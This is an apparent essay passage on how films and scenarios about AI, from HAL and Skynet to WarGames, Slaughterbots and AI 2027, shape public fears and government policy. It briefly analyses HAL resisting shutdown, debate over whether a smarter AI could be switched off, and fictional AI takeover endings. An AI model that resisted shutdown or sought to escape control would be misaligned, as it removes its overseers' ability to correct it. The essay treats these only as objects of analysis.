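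To do what HAL does, a machine has to recognize that it can be switched off and that this would stop it from reaching its goal. This kind of self-knowledge is only information about the machine's situation, much like a chess program's information about its own king.

### A long war that people win

The war in the *Terminator* films lasts for decades, which is possible only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched. A machine far better than people at strategy would have no reason to fight this way. It could wait until it was sure of winning, or get what it wanted without a fight. In *Ex Machina*, the robot Ava defeats two men mostly by talking to one of them. On NPR's *Cineplexity*, Geoff Brumfiel chose it as the film that scares him most, because he realized at the end that he had never known what Ava was thinking.

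A person waiting for AI to attack would miss two slower dangers. Some of the academics in Chubb and colleagues' study mentioned "enfeeblement", in which people become powerless and subservient to AI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that many smaller harms could accumulate until society can no longer recover from a shock.

Worrying about war isn't foolish, however. Skynet is a military system, and Brumfiel's colleague Scott Detrow thought of it because of the growing use of AI in drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Although *The Terminator* is a poor forecast of a machine's strategy, it still raises a reasonable objection to giving a machine weapons.

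In *The Terminator*, Skynet sends an assassin back in time because the human resistance has already beaten it. Human victories make better films than sudden extinction, as Bostrom's good-story bias would predict, but screenwriters sometimes struggle to explain why people survive long enough to win. In *The Matrix*, the machines farm human bodies for electricity. Brumfiel complained that this "thermodynamically makes no sense", because a body uses more energy than it gives back, so real machines would need a better reason to keep people alive.

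Bowman's victory over HAL is more believable. He climbs into the room that holds HAL's memory and removes the modules one by one. This works because all of HAL is in one room on one ship and Bowman knows where it is. People can still switch off today's AI systems. Researchers disagree about whether people could switch off a more intelligent machine that had expected them to try, and Bowman's success is not evidence that they could.

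### The man who built it

In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor learns that an engineer called Miles Dyson will create the technology behind Skynet, so she goes to his house to kill him, but she can't bring herself to do it. He then helps her destroy his laboratory, and the characters believe they have prevented the war with the machines. The plan makes sense only if the invention depends on one man and one building.

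Real AI systems come from companies with thousands of employees, and they depend on chip factories, investors and extensive published research. Those companies also have rivals. Brumfiel compared AI to nuclear weapons, whose makers knew they were a bad idea but feared that someone else would build them first. If Dyson had worked for a real company, a competitor might have completed the same work a year later.

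The belief in a lone genius is partly right, because a few chief executives have great influence over what gets built. Some of them also seem to like being seen this way. Stephen Cave told the University of Cambridge that Elon Musk and other technologists had deliberately modelled themselves on film characters such as Iron Man.

AI researchers in films are nearly always men. *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) covers 142 influential films made between 1920 and 2020, of which 86 show an AI researcher. Only 9 of the 116 AI professionals in these films were women, or 8 percent, compared with 22 percent in real life. The women who do appear, such as Susan Calvin in the 2004 film of *I, Robot*, are few, and as a group they tend to have low status and are likely to die. Comparing a century of films with today's workforce is a little unfair to the older films, but 8 percent would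 be low for almost any recent decade.

Women directed very few of these 142 films. A man and a woman co-directed one, and the Wachowski sisters made four. Participants in the Royal Society's workshops linked this narrow range of filmmakers partly to money. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, has complained that studios approve new films because they resemble old ones. Participants also suggested that the fears in these stories are related to who tells them. Colonial rulers used to justify their power by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they ruled, and a story in which a cleverer machine takes over may reflect that history.

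This would help explain why the stories are so often about domination, but it doesn't make domination by machines any less likely. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese comics. Neither character is based on a study of how superior machines would behave.

### Dismissing a danger because it was in a film

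The false expectation of killer cyborgs can also discredit real warnings about AI. A reader who knows that such cyborgs are nonsense might reasonably dismiss an article that features one. Javorsky says that when her institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". The Royal Society's workshops found the same habit in the British press.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) lists "association with science fiction" among the ways society could fail to discuss existential risk properly, because people may take a danger less seriously if it reminds them of entertainment.

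*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down people's stated opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Two speakers argued that the public fears a robot takeover because of a century of stories about it, so the fear is cultural conditioning and not a rational assessment. Bory and colleagues write that humanlike AI "has only been material for science fiction". Emma Hoes, a political scientist at Zurich, contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom" in a social media post announcing her study of AI risk. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls her wording "totally inappropriate" but accepts her findings.

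Almost all the academics in Chubb and colleagues' interviews also thought superintelligence belonged to fiction. One scientist called the idea that machines could substitute for people "absolute nonsense", because AI systems were inflexible and could do only narrow tasks. That description was fairly accurate in the summer of 2020, but it no longer fits chatbots. The scientist wrongly treated the limits of existing software as permanent.

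These examples show that people use the label, but not that it changes anyone's mind. Someone may reject the danger on technical grounds and mention films only to be rude. If anything, experiments with the public point the other way. Reminders of science fiction didn't significantly raise support for AI in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, or for autonomous weapons in Young and Carpenter's. Neither team asked whether people took the warning seriously, so the question remains open. But the clear cases of dismissal come mostly from experts, who have more reason to worry about looking foolish.

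In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and referred to "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", without mentioning science fiction. The philosopher Huw Price criticizes them in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is his slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

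Price uses air travel to suggest how low the bar should be. He assumes about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year. The chance of a serious accident on any one flight is then

3 / (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

Price rounds this to 1 in 10 million and treats it as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could kill everyone. The median AI researcher in the earlier survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, which is 500,000 times higher. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for a single flight and the other is for the whole future of AI. But even if the researchers' estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 500 times Price's limit.

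One objection is that anyone could then block anything by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price accepts that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but he points out that leading scientists' estimates for AI are not. Another objection is that those estimates are little more than guesses. He answers that engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either when they warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*'s seals in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded in 1986.

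Price's rule is a good reason to investigate a warning, even one that sounds like a film plot. But it doesn't settle what to do after the investigation, since banning a useful technology could also cause deaths.

### Do dramatic dangers hide present ones?

*Nature*'s editors dismissed a distant danger, but they also wanted people to pay attention to the harm AI was already doing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the same case that year in *Scientific American*, and many researchers who study biased or intrusive software agree with them.

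Bory and colleagues distinguish "strong AI narratives", about machines with human or superhuman abilities, from "weak AI narratives", about existing systems. They think the strong ones take up far too much of the public debate. In March 2023, for example, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. Bory and colleagues worry that such warnings leave less room for discussing discrimination, fake images and the use of artists' work without permission. They also think the warnings affect funding, because rich people may spend money on preventing a distant apocalypse instead of on existing problems.

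They say it would make no sense to rule out superhuman AI. Their evidence also weakens the claim that the idea has displaced everything else. They found sweeping language about AI mainly in the introductions to policy documents. The rules themselves usually deal with existing systems. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lists uses in education, public services and border control as high-risk.

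The distinction between strong and weak narratives has also become harder to apply. Bory and colleagues count every existing system as weak AI, so a news report about the Hugging Face break-in is a weak narrative, even though losing control of machines used to be the subject of strong ones.

Chubb and colleagues are more concerned with the stories that nobody tells. Their interviewees said that much of AI's use is in factories, farms, warehouses and postal sorting, where few writers or members of the public go. One admitted that many stories about AI "are going to be boring stories". Others would be more interesting. For example, an academic with very poor eyesight longed for self-driving cars, while their partner distrusted computers and hated the idea. A novelist could write about their disagreement without a robot uprising.

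The interviewees thought that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from such matters. Their opinion is useful, but Chubb and colleagues didn't test whether the public was distracted. They say they studied what experts believe about AI stories, not the stories themselves, and their questions assumed that some stories were dominant and others missing.

### An experiment on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for this distraction in 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

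Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in how it was written. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they said whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

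The existential headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
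|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large is their impact? | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large is their impact? | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

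The *p*-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With the usual threshold of 0.05, and no real effects at all, they could expect

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

After adjustment for "discoveries" that arise by luck alone, only the increase in the first experiment is statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 points, the only result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly misses the threshold and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

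People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which warnings about jobs did best and warnings about extinction did worst. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

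Her qualifier "automatically" is sensible. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But the participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas Bory and colleagues worry about years of coverage. The headlines were also presented as news, so the results may not apply to films.

More importantly, a person in a survey can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but newspapers have limited front-page space, parliamentary committees have limited time, and research funds have limited money. Dramatic warnings could therefore take space and money from present harms even if no reader became less worried about those harms. They could also have the opposite effect, by persuading editors and politicians that AI as a whole deserves more attention.

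To find out whether work on present harms shrinks when talk of extinction grows, researchers would have to track what newspapers print and what governments fund over several years. There is a little evidence from social media. *Position* cites a 2020 study by Neri and Cozman in which actual harms from AI did not cause posts to spread virally. That doesn't show that predictions of doom had drawn the audience away, because a report about biased software may struggle to find readers even when nobody is predicting doom.

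## What happens when officials reason from films and scenarios?

Governments can give serious attention to only a few subjects at a time, and films have occasionally affected which ones they choose. The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983). In the film, a teenager breaks into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war.

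### Reagan's question

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The film's co-writer, Lawrence Lasker, arranged the screening. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he says that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties, and that he called Nancy Reagan's office the day after spotting her in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway.

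The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes how Reagan put down his index cards and told them the plot, while some of the lawmakers hid smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Vessey's answer came from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been hacking Soviet and Chinese systems, and he assumed those countries could learn to do the same.

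Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed a directive known as NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It required agencies to secure every system that handled classified information and to protect other sensitive government systems in proportion to the threat, and it put the NSA's director in charge of the work. It also called on the government to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private owners. This is milder than Kaplan's account, in which the directive gave the NSA responsibility for all the nation's computers, including personal ones.

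Even so, many people disliked giving a spy agency such a large domestic role. The GAO, Congress's auditor, called the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), but Representative Jack Brooks later got a law passed that overrode it.

This work had begun before Reagan asked his question. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and roam around it. A 1977 presidential directive already covered telecommunications security. According to a CIA cover note on a draft of its replacement, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite the directive. The group first met on 29 August 1983,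 about eleven weeks after Vessey's answer, and worked from a draft that the NSA had prepared.

The note doesn't mention the film, but it says that adding computers to the directive "significantly changes the scope", and one would expect that change if Reagan's question had mattered. However, the NSA stood to gain authority from the change and may have wanted it anyway. Real break-ins were also in the news that summer, because a group of young people from Milwaukee calling themselves the 414s had been breaking into other people's computers.

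There is good evidence that the film prompted the question. Kaplan drew on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library, and Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, also says that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress. The evidence that the question produced the directive is weaker. Kaplan says the question set off the memos and studies that led to it, but the surviving draft would look much the same if the NSA had chosen the timing itself.

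Weinberg flatly denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, since Reagan had formed his views on both long before. The denial doesn't cover computer security, and a president in 1983 probably had few settled views on that subject. Weinberg also remembers that it was Nancy Reagan who asked, when the film ended, whether it could really happen.

### The danger the film left out

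Congress was working on computer crime before *WarGames*. A senator introduced the first bill in 1977, and the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a September 1982 hearing on a later one. None of these bills passed. According to the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston in MEL Magazine, committees watched clips from the film in hearings after it came out, and someone described it as a realistic picture of the threat. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against breaking into computers.

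*Computer Crime* (1986), a chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, says publicity about hackers seems to have provided some of the motivation for finally acting on computer crime. It calls the significance of teenage hackers "overblown" and says experts agreed almost unanimously that employees with permission to use a computer did far more damage than outsiders.

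An invented example shows what this kind of mistake can cost. Suppose a department suffers 100 serious computer crimes a year, of which its own staff commit 80 and outsiders commit 20. It can afford only one of two projects. Better locks would stop half of the outsiders, and better supervision would stop a quarter of the staff:

locks: 0.5 × 20 = 10 crimes prevented

supervision: 0.25 × 80 = 20 crimes prevented

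Supervision prevents twice as many incidents as locks do, even though it is half as effective against the people it targets. But an official who has just watched WarGames, in which a boy dials into a NORAD computer, will probably think of locks rather than supervision.

Congress partly made this mistake. The sponsor of the 1984 law built it around trespass, meaning improper access to certain kinds of information, and the film shows a trespassing outsider. He also had a reason unrelated to the film. Earlier bills had failed partly because they seemed to extend federal power too far, and a narrow trespass law avoided that objection.

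Some legislators weren't misled. In *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials complained that the media consistently focused on hackers when authorized staff were the greatest threat. It recommended tighter clearance procedures for federal workers who handle sensitive data. It had heard from one of the 414s, but also from Ware and other specialists.

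In *WarGames*, the boy's break-in is so dangerous only because the military has handed control of its missiles to a computer that can't tell a game from a war. This second danger is closer to the subject of superintelligence. General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, told the screenwriters he loved their message about keeping humans involved in decisions about launching missiles. Officials acted on the film's break-in through the published directive and the 1984 law, but neither document deals with computer control of weapons.

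### Biden and the Entity

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is the Entity, a sentient AI that has escaped human control. In the opening minutes it sinks a submarine and kills the crew. President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David, and on 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI. The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and called for testing standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

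The link between the film and the order comes from Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed assumed that Biden was already worried, and he didn't say that the film had led to the order.

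Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) reported in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order* that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign, although they also wrote that the order was months in the making. Kilander's (2023) headline, *Biden’s AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission*, was closer to what Reed had said because it was about Biden's concerns rather than his order.

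Boak and O'Brien list Biden's other work on AI. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his Cabinet. He questioned technology executives and civil-society groups several times, and scientists showed him how AI could model floods. In June, before the film opened on 12 July, he told advocates at a San Francisco hotel to take as long as they needed. On the Thursday before he signed the order, he and his aides went over it in a meeting planned for 30 minutes that lasted 70.

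Demonstrations seem to have affected Biden more than the film did. He saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and he heard software imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien report that false images and sounds led him to make labelling a priority. They don't connect any part of the order with the Entity. The rule on sharing safety tests comes closest to the film's subject, but it built on promises companies had already made to the White House. The film may have added to Biden's sense of urgency, but the only evidence for this is one sentence from an aide who was promoting the order at the time.

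President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. It didn't mention the film, and the Tom Cruise headlines don't seem to have contributed to the repeal. But Reed's anecdote made the order sound less carefully prepared than it was, and such headlines give opponents an easy way to mock a policy without reading it. Supporters of autonomous weapons similarly accused campaigners of getting their fears from science fiction.

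### A film made for diplomats

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) in an open attempt to influence officials. In it, a salesman shows an applauding audience a drone small enough to sit in his palm. The drone recognizes a face, flies at it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students.

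Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, during the first formal United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. By the campaigners' count, the number of countries calling for a ban rose that week from 19 to 22.

Governments had agreed to hold those talks in December 2016, almost a year before the film came out, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been lobbying them since 2013. Diplomats don't usually change their country's position because of a film, so the three new supporters had probably made up their minds at home. In 2019 the countries taking part adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, but by mid-2026 they still hadn't agreed on a treaty. *Slaughterbots* gave the subject publicity, but it's unknown whether it changed any government's decision.

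### Dates that look like predictions

*AI 2027* is a scenario intended as both a forecast and a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, sometimes month by month, as its AI systems take over AI research. China steals one of the systems, and the two countries race each other. In one ending, the race continues and the machines kill everyone, and in the other, the Americans slow down and people survive.

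In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

In the scenario's worse ending, this is roughly why American officials don't stop in time. Vance may have understood that and disagreed, or the theft by Chinese spies may have made a stronger impression on him than what the machines did afterwards. Either way, its writers couldn't control what an official took from it.

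The scenario reached the vice president, which most policy papers do not, but there is no sign that it changed what the government did. Vance had told a summit in Paris that February, before the scenario came out, that he was there to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. In July the White House published an AI plan whose title began "Winning the Race".

The year in AI 2027's title also caused trouble, because few people who have heard only the title would know how uncertain the date was. The authors considered 2027 a likely year for the main events, but most of them thought somewhat later dates were about as plausible. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's own median estimate for human-level AI (the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late) was 2028. By late 2025 he had moved it to around 2030, and he has continued to revise it.

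In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the predictions for 2025. They found that the measurable ones, such as benchmark scores, had advanced at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive ones were roughly on schedule. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress continued at 65 percent of the expected pace, this would take

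23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months

and so happen around March 2028. The real pace could rise or fall, so this is only a way of reading the grade. It means that an official who had prepared for March 2027 would have been a year early, which is a small error for most government planning. But if she had told her minister that the scenario predicted 2027, he might decide in 2027 that the whole thing had been nonsense.

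Publishing a grade for the forecast was unusual and deserves credit. Nobody can grade *The Terminator* this way, because it was not presented as a forecast.

### Stories that defence ministries order

Some governments commission their own fiction. In 2019 France's Defence Innovation Agency announced a "Red Team" of science-fiction writers to imagine threats that its planners might miss. About ten writers and artists worked with military and scientific advisers until 2023 on scenarios set between 2030 and 2060. In one, people live inside personalized versions of reality that filter what they see and hear, and the army has to evacuate a city whose inhabitants don't all perceive the same danger. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory published a collection of eight commissioned stories in 2023.

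Commissioning fiction has clear advantages over a president watching a film. A ministry can ask for several futures, so that no single plot dominates, and experts can correct a writer before anyone acts on the story. But unlike a film studio, the government is commissioning stories partly about itself, so a writer paid by the army may hesitate to imagine a future in which the army is the main problem.

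It is hard to say whether any of this has improved a decision. The French ministry published some of its scenarios and kept others secret, and no public evaluation seems to show that any of them changed a plan or a purchase. A ministry could test this fairly without much difficulty by giving half of its planning teams a commissioned story and the other half an ordinary briefing on the same subject. All the teams would then list threats, and outside experts would judge the lists. If the teams with the story mostly listed variations of its plot, the story would have narrowed their thinking.

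### When briefings had failed

Willis Ware's experience is the best argument for letting stories influence officials. His 1967 warning had little effect on presidents for 16 years. When Lasker and his co-writer Walter Parkes asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them that NORAD's computer was supposed to be closed, but some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. That reassured them enough to go ahead, and within a few years the president was repeating Ware's point to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

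David Kirby, who studies how scientists work with filmmakers, calls this the "WarGames effect". He says in MEL Magazine that scientists advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects from space threatening Earth, to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously. Public hearings on such objects followed.

A film can also help with a decision that officials already know they have to make. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the Covid-19 pandemic, said in 2021 that *Contagion* (2011) had made him expect a fierce row over who should get a vaccine first, so he wanted the order of priority settled early. He added that the film wasn't his main source of advice. Scientists had helped to make *Contagion*, and a screenwriter is well placed to foresee such a row because it depends on how people behave.

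However, people tend to remember the cases in which the danger turned out to be real. Reagan was also enthusiastic about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Bankston says the science-fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle directly inspired it, but this may give them too much credit, because other people had also pressed the idea on Reagan. The government spent billions of dollars on the plan but never built the shield Reagan had described.

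Reagan announced the missile shield on television in March 1983, after consulting very few people. Three months later, after watching *WarGames*, he asked someone who could find out whether its plot was possible before acting on it. The film was useful because it prompted that inquiry, which could just as well have shown that the plot was nonsense.

### Checks an official can apply

Dillon and Craig want an expert to judge whether a story's events fairly represent the general case. An official can rarely consult a literary scholar, but she can do much of this herself. Suppose she works in a foreign ministry, and her minister has just watched *Slaughterbots* and wants to know whether to support a ban.

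She should first write down the claim without mentioning the film. For example, she might write, "Cheap drones that choose human targets by themselves could let a small group kill very large numbers of people." If she can't, the minister got a feeling from the film but no claim that anyone can check.

Next she should list what has to be true for the claim to hold. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, did this soon after the film came out. He argued that the film relied on four assumptions: governments would mass-produce such drones, no good defence existed, governments couldn't keep the drones away from terrorists, and terrorists could organize a large attack with them. He thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful. Russell and three colleagues replied that mass production was entirely feasible and that nobody had a reliable defence.

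The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for and against Scharre's objections. Ukraine and Russia each make small attack drones by the million, so his doubt about mass production looks weaker. But both armies also stop some of the drones with nets hung over roads. People still steer most of these drones, which are larger than the ones in the film. The two assumptions about terrorists remain largely untested.

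She should also check any number that the film gives. The salesman says that a $25 million order can kill half a city. A simple attack drone in Ukraine costs about $500, so the money would buy

25,000,000 / 500 = 50,000 drones

The London think tank RUSI reported in 2025 that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 30 percent of the drones in the order got through and each killed one person, they would kill 15,000 people. That is less than half the population of any large city, but far more people than any terrorist attack has killed. The estimate could be too low, because drones that steer themselves are harder to jam, or too high, because a city would have some defences. The salesman's claim is probably exaggerated, but the danger is still worth a minister's time.

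Then she should look for similar harms that the film leaves out, as the House subcommittee did when it pointed to dishonest staff. A treaty that banned only palm-sized drones with face recognition would not cover a larger weapon that misidentifies a school bus as a military truck, or software that recommends targets to an officer who has a few seconds to approve each one. Neither appears in *Slaughterbots*, and both could kill civilians without a terrorist involved.

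She should ask who would gain from the proposed rule. NSDD-145 gave new authority to the agency that had supplied the first draft, and Congress objected to that more than to the idea of secure computers. Similarly, a country might support a weapons ban because it is behind in drone technology, or oppose one because it has a large drone industry. These motives don't make the ban right or wrong, but the minister should know about them before deciding how much weight to give another government's advice.

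Finally, she should write her recommendation so it would read the same if nobody had made the film. It would give the evidence from Ukraine, the arguments about who is responsible when a machine picks the wrong target, and the likely effect of a treaty that some of the largest military powers refuse to sign. It should also include a date for reviewing the evidence, since drones are changing quickly. If a reporter later asks whether the minister got his policy from an eight-minute film on YouTube, she can use the memo to show the reasons for it.

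## Can better stories be written on purpose?

The French and British defence ministries commissioned stories for their own planners, and charities, researchers and technology companies have since begun to commission them for the public. Some of the public would welcome this, including a few of the Budapest students, who told Vicsek and Pinter that they wanted more hopeful science fiction. One student complained that people just keep adapting to new technology instead of developing it "for a future we want".

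### A good day in 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to make *Slaughterbots*, held a contest for hopeful futures called the *Worldbuilding competition*. The rules set every entry in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. They also required a world in which the United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, and there has been no major war or other global catastrophe. Entrants had to make this world plausible, but they didn't have to show that it was likely.

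Each team described one day in the lives of two people, answered a set of questions and made a picture, video or piece of music. It also wrote a timeline with two events and one statistic for each year from 2022 to 2045. A complete timeline therefore needed

24 × 2 = 48 events

Most novels about intelligent machines skip these years of gradual change. The accounts of a single day were also a good idea, because readers can picture themselves working a hospital shift.

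The FLI Worldbuilding Contest attracted 144 teams from 44 countries, who competed for up to $100,000. Scientific American describes one world in which a central AI shares out goods fairly and another with digital nations that have no territory. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a team from two Cambridge research centres won second prize. Its entry, "Core Central", imagines a world governed with the help of a single, centralized AGI.

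The rules let entrants skip the hardest part by assuming that nothing had gone terribly wrong. One entrant said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop as fast as it did in their own story and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. The entrant did expect humanity to survive, but because they thought AGI would come more slowly. The story can still show readers something worth wanting, but someone who read only about the pleasant day in 2045 wouldn't know how unlikely the entrant thought it was to get there that way.

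The institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts. In the winning script, AI serves everyone in a town equally well, and then somebody commits the first murder in a generation. This premise is a good answer to the complaint that stories about happy societies have no plots.

### Working backwards from an agreed future

In participatory backcasting, a group agrees on a future it wants and then works back to the steps that would lead there, whereas most planners start with the present and ask what will probably happen next. The Canadian researcher John Robinson developed the method for energy policy in the 1980s.

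Suppose a town council wants a future in which anyone whose planning application a machine rejects can have a person reconsider it within a week. Working backward from that goal, the council would need officials with the skill and authority to overrule the machine. Before the council could train them, the machine would have to record its reasons in a form they could check. So the first step, which the council could take this year, is to refuse to buy any system that doesn't keep such records.

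Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting because it requires participants to describe a good future in detail, which the students found so difficult. They cite a 2025 study in which Köves and colleagues used the method with AI experts, who came up with "entangled AI", meaning AI closely bound up with well-being, nature and justice. This vision is more ambitious than a robot that washes the dishes, but it is still rather abstract.

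Backcasting works best when the participants control the steps. A council can change its own contracts, but it can't make a foreign government or a rival company follow the plan, and a superintelligent machine might have plans of its own. Like a plot, a backcast also depends on every step going right. Vicsek and Pinter themselves say the method tends to produce ideas about fairness and everyday uses of AI, so it may add little to how people picture superintelligence. They also note that most of these exercises stay in expert workshops. The public sees the results only if a teacher, journalist or filmmaker uses them.

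### Warnings made to order

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute paid for frightening stories instead. For its contest *Superintelligence Imagined*, it asked artists to answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Nine judges chose among more than 180 entries and awarded $70,000 in prizes. They gave most weight to how well an entry conveyed the risks, but also considered scientific accuracy and how easily the work could reach a large audience.

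Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* won the contest's grand prize. Another winner, Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, shows a president announcing a plan to an ecstatic crowd, while the people who have to carry it out wonder why it needs so many data centres and why nobody is allowed to ask. Neither work relies on a robot army, so the contest produced warnings that avoid some of the mistakes in *The Terminator*.

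However, the institute had decided the answer before anyone entered. It stated in its brief that humanity should expect to lose control of superintelligent machines by default, and it linked to opposing arguments mainly so that artists could answer them. One judge noticed a related problem in *Ctrl+Cmd*, which received an honourable mention. In this game about running an AI company, nearly every technological advance seemed to lower the player's score for benefiting humanity, and the judge couldn't tell why. Players of a game like that learn to see progress as bad without getting a reason they can check.

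The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026, takes a less settled view. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks what AI is, why it is good and why it is bad. The filmmakers interviewed more than 40 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Roher concluded that AI will be both a disaster and a blessing, and that people can still steer it.

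The campaign around the film takes a much firmer position than the film does. Tristan Harris, who appears in it, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which wants stricter rules for AI companies. The center's *The AI Doc* offers viewers a discussion guide and seven principles, including that AI must not be designed to mimic humanity. When the film reached Netflix in September, the center asked supporters in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) to share it with five people and help create "massive public pressure".

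In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris explained how such pressure might work. He thinks the race to build AI will change once people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival. Vice President Vance's answer about pausing AI shows that at least one government was far from that point in 2025.

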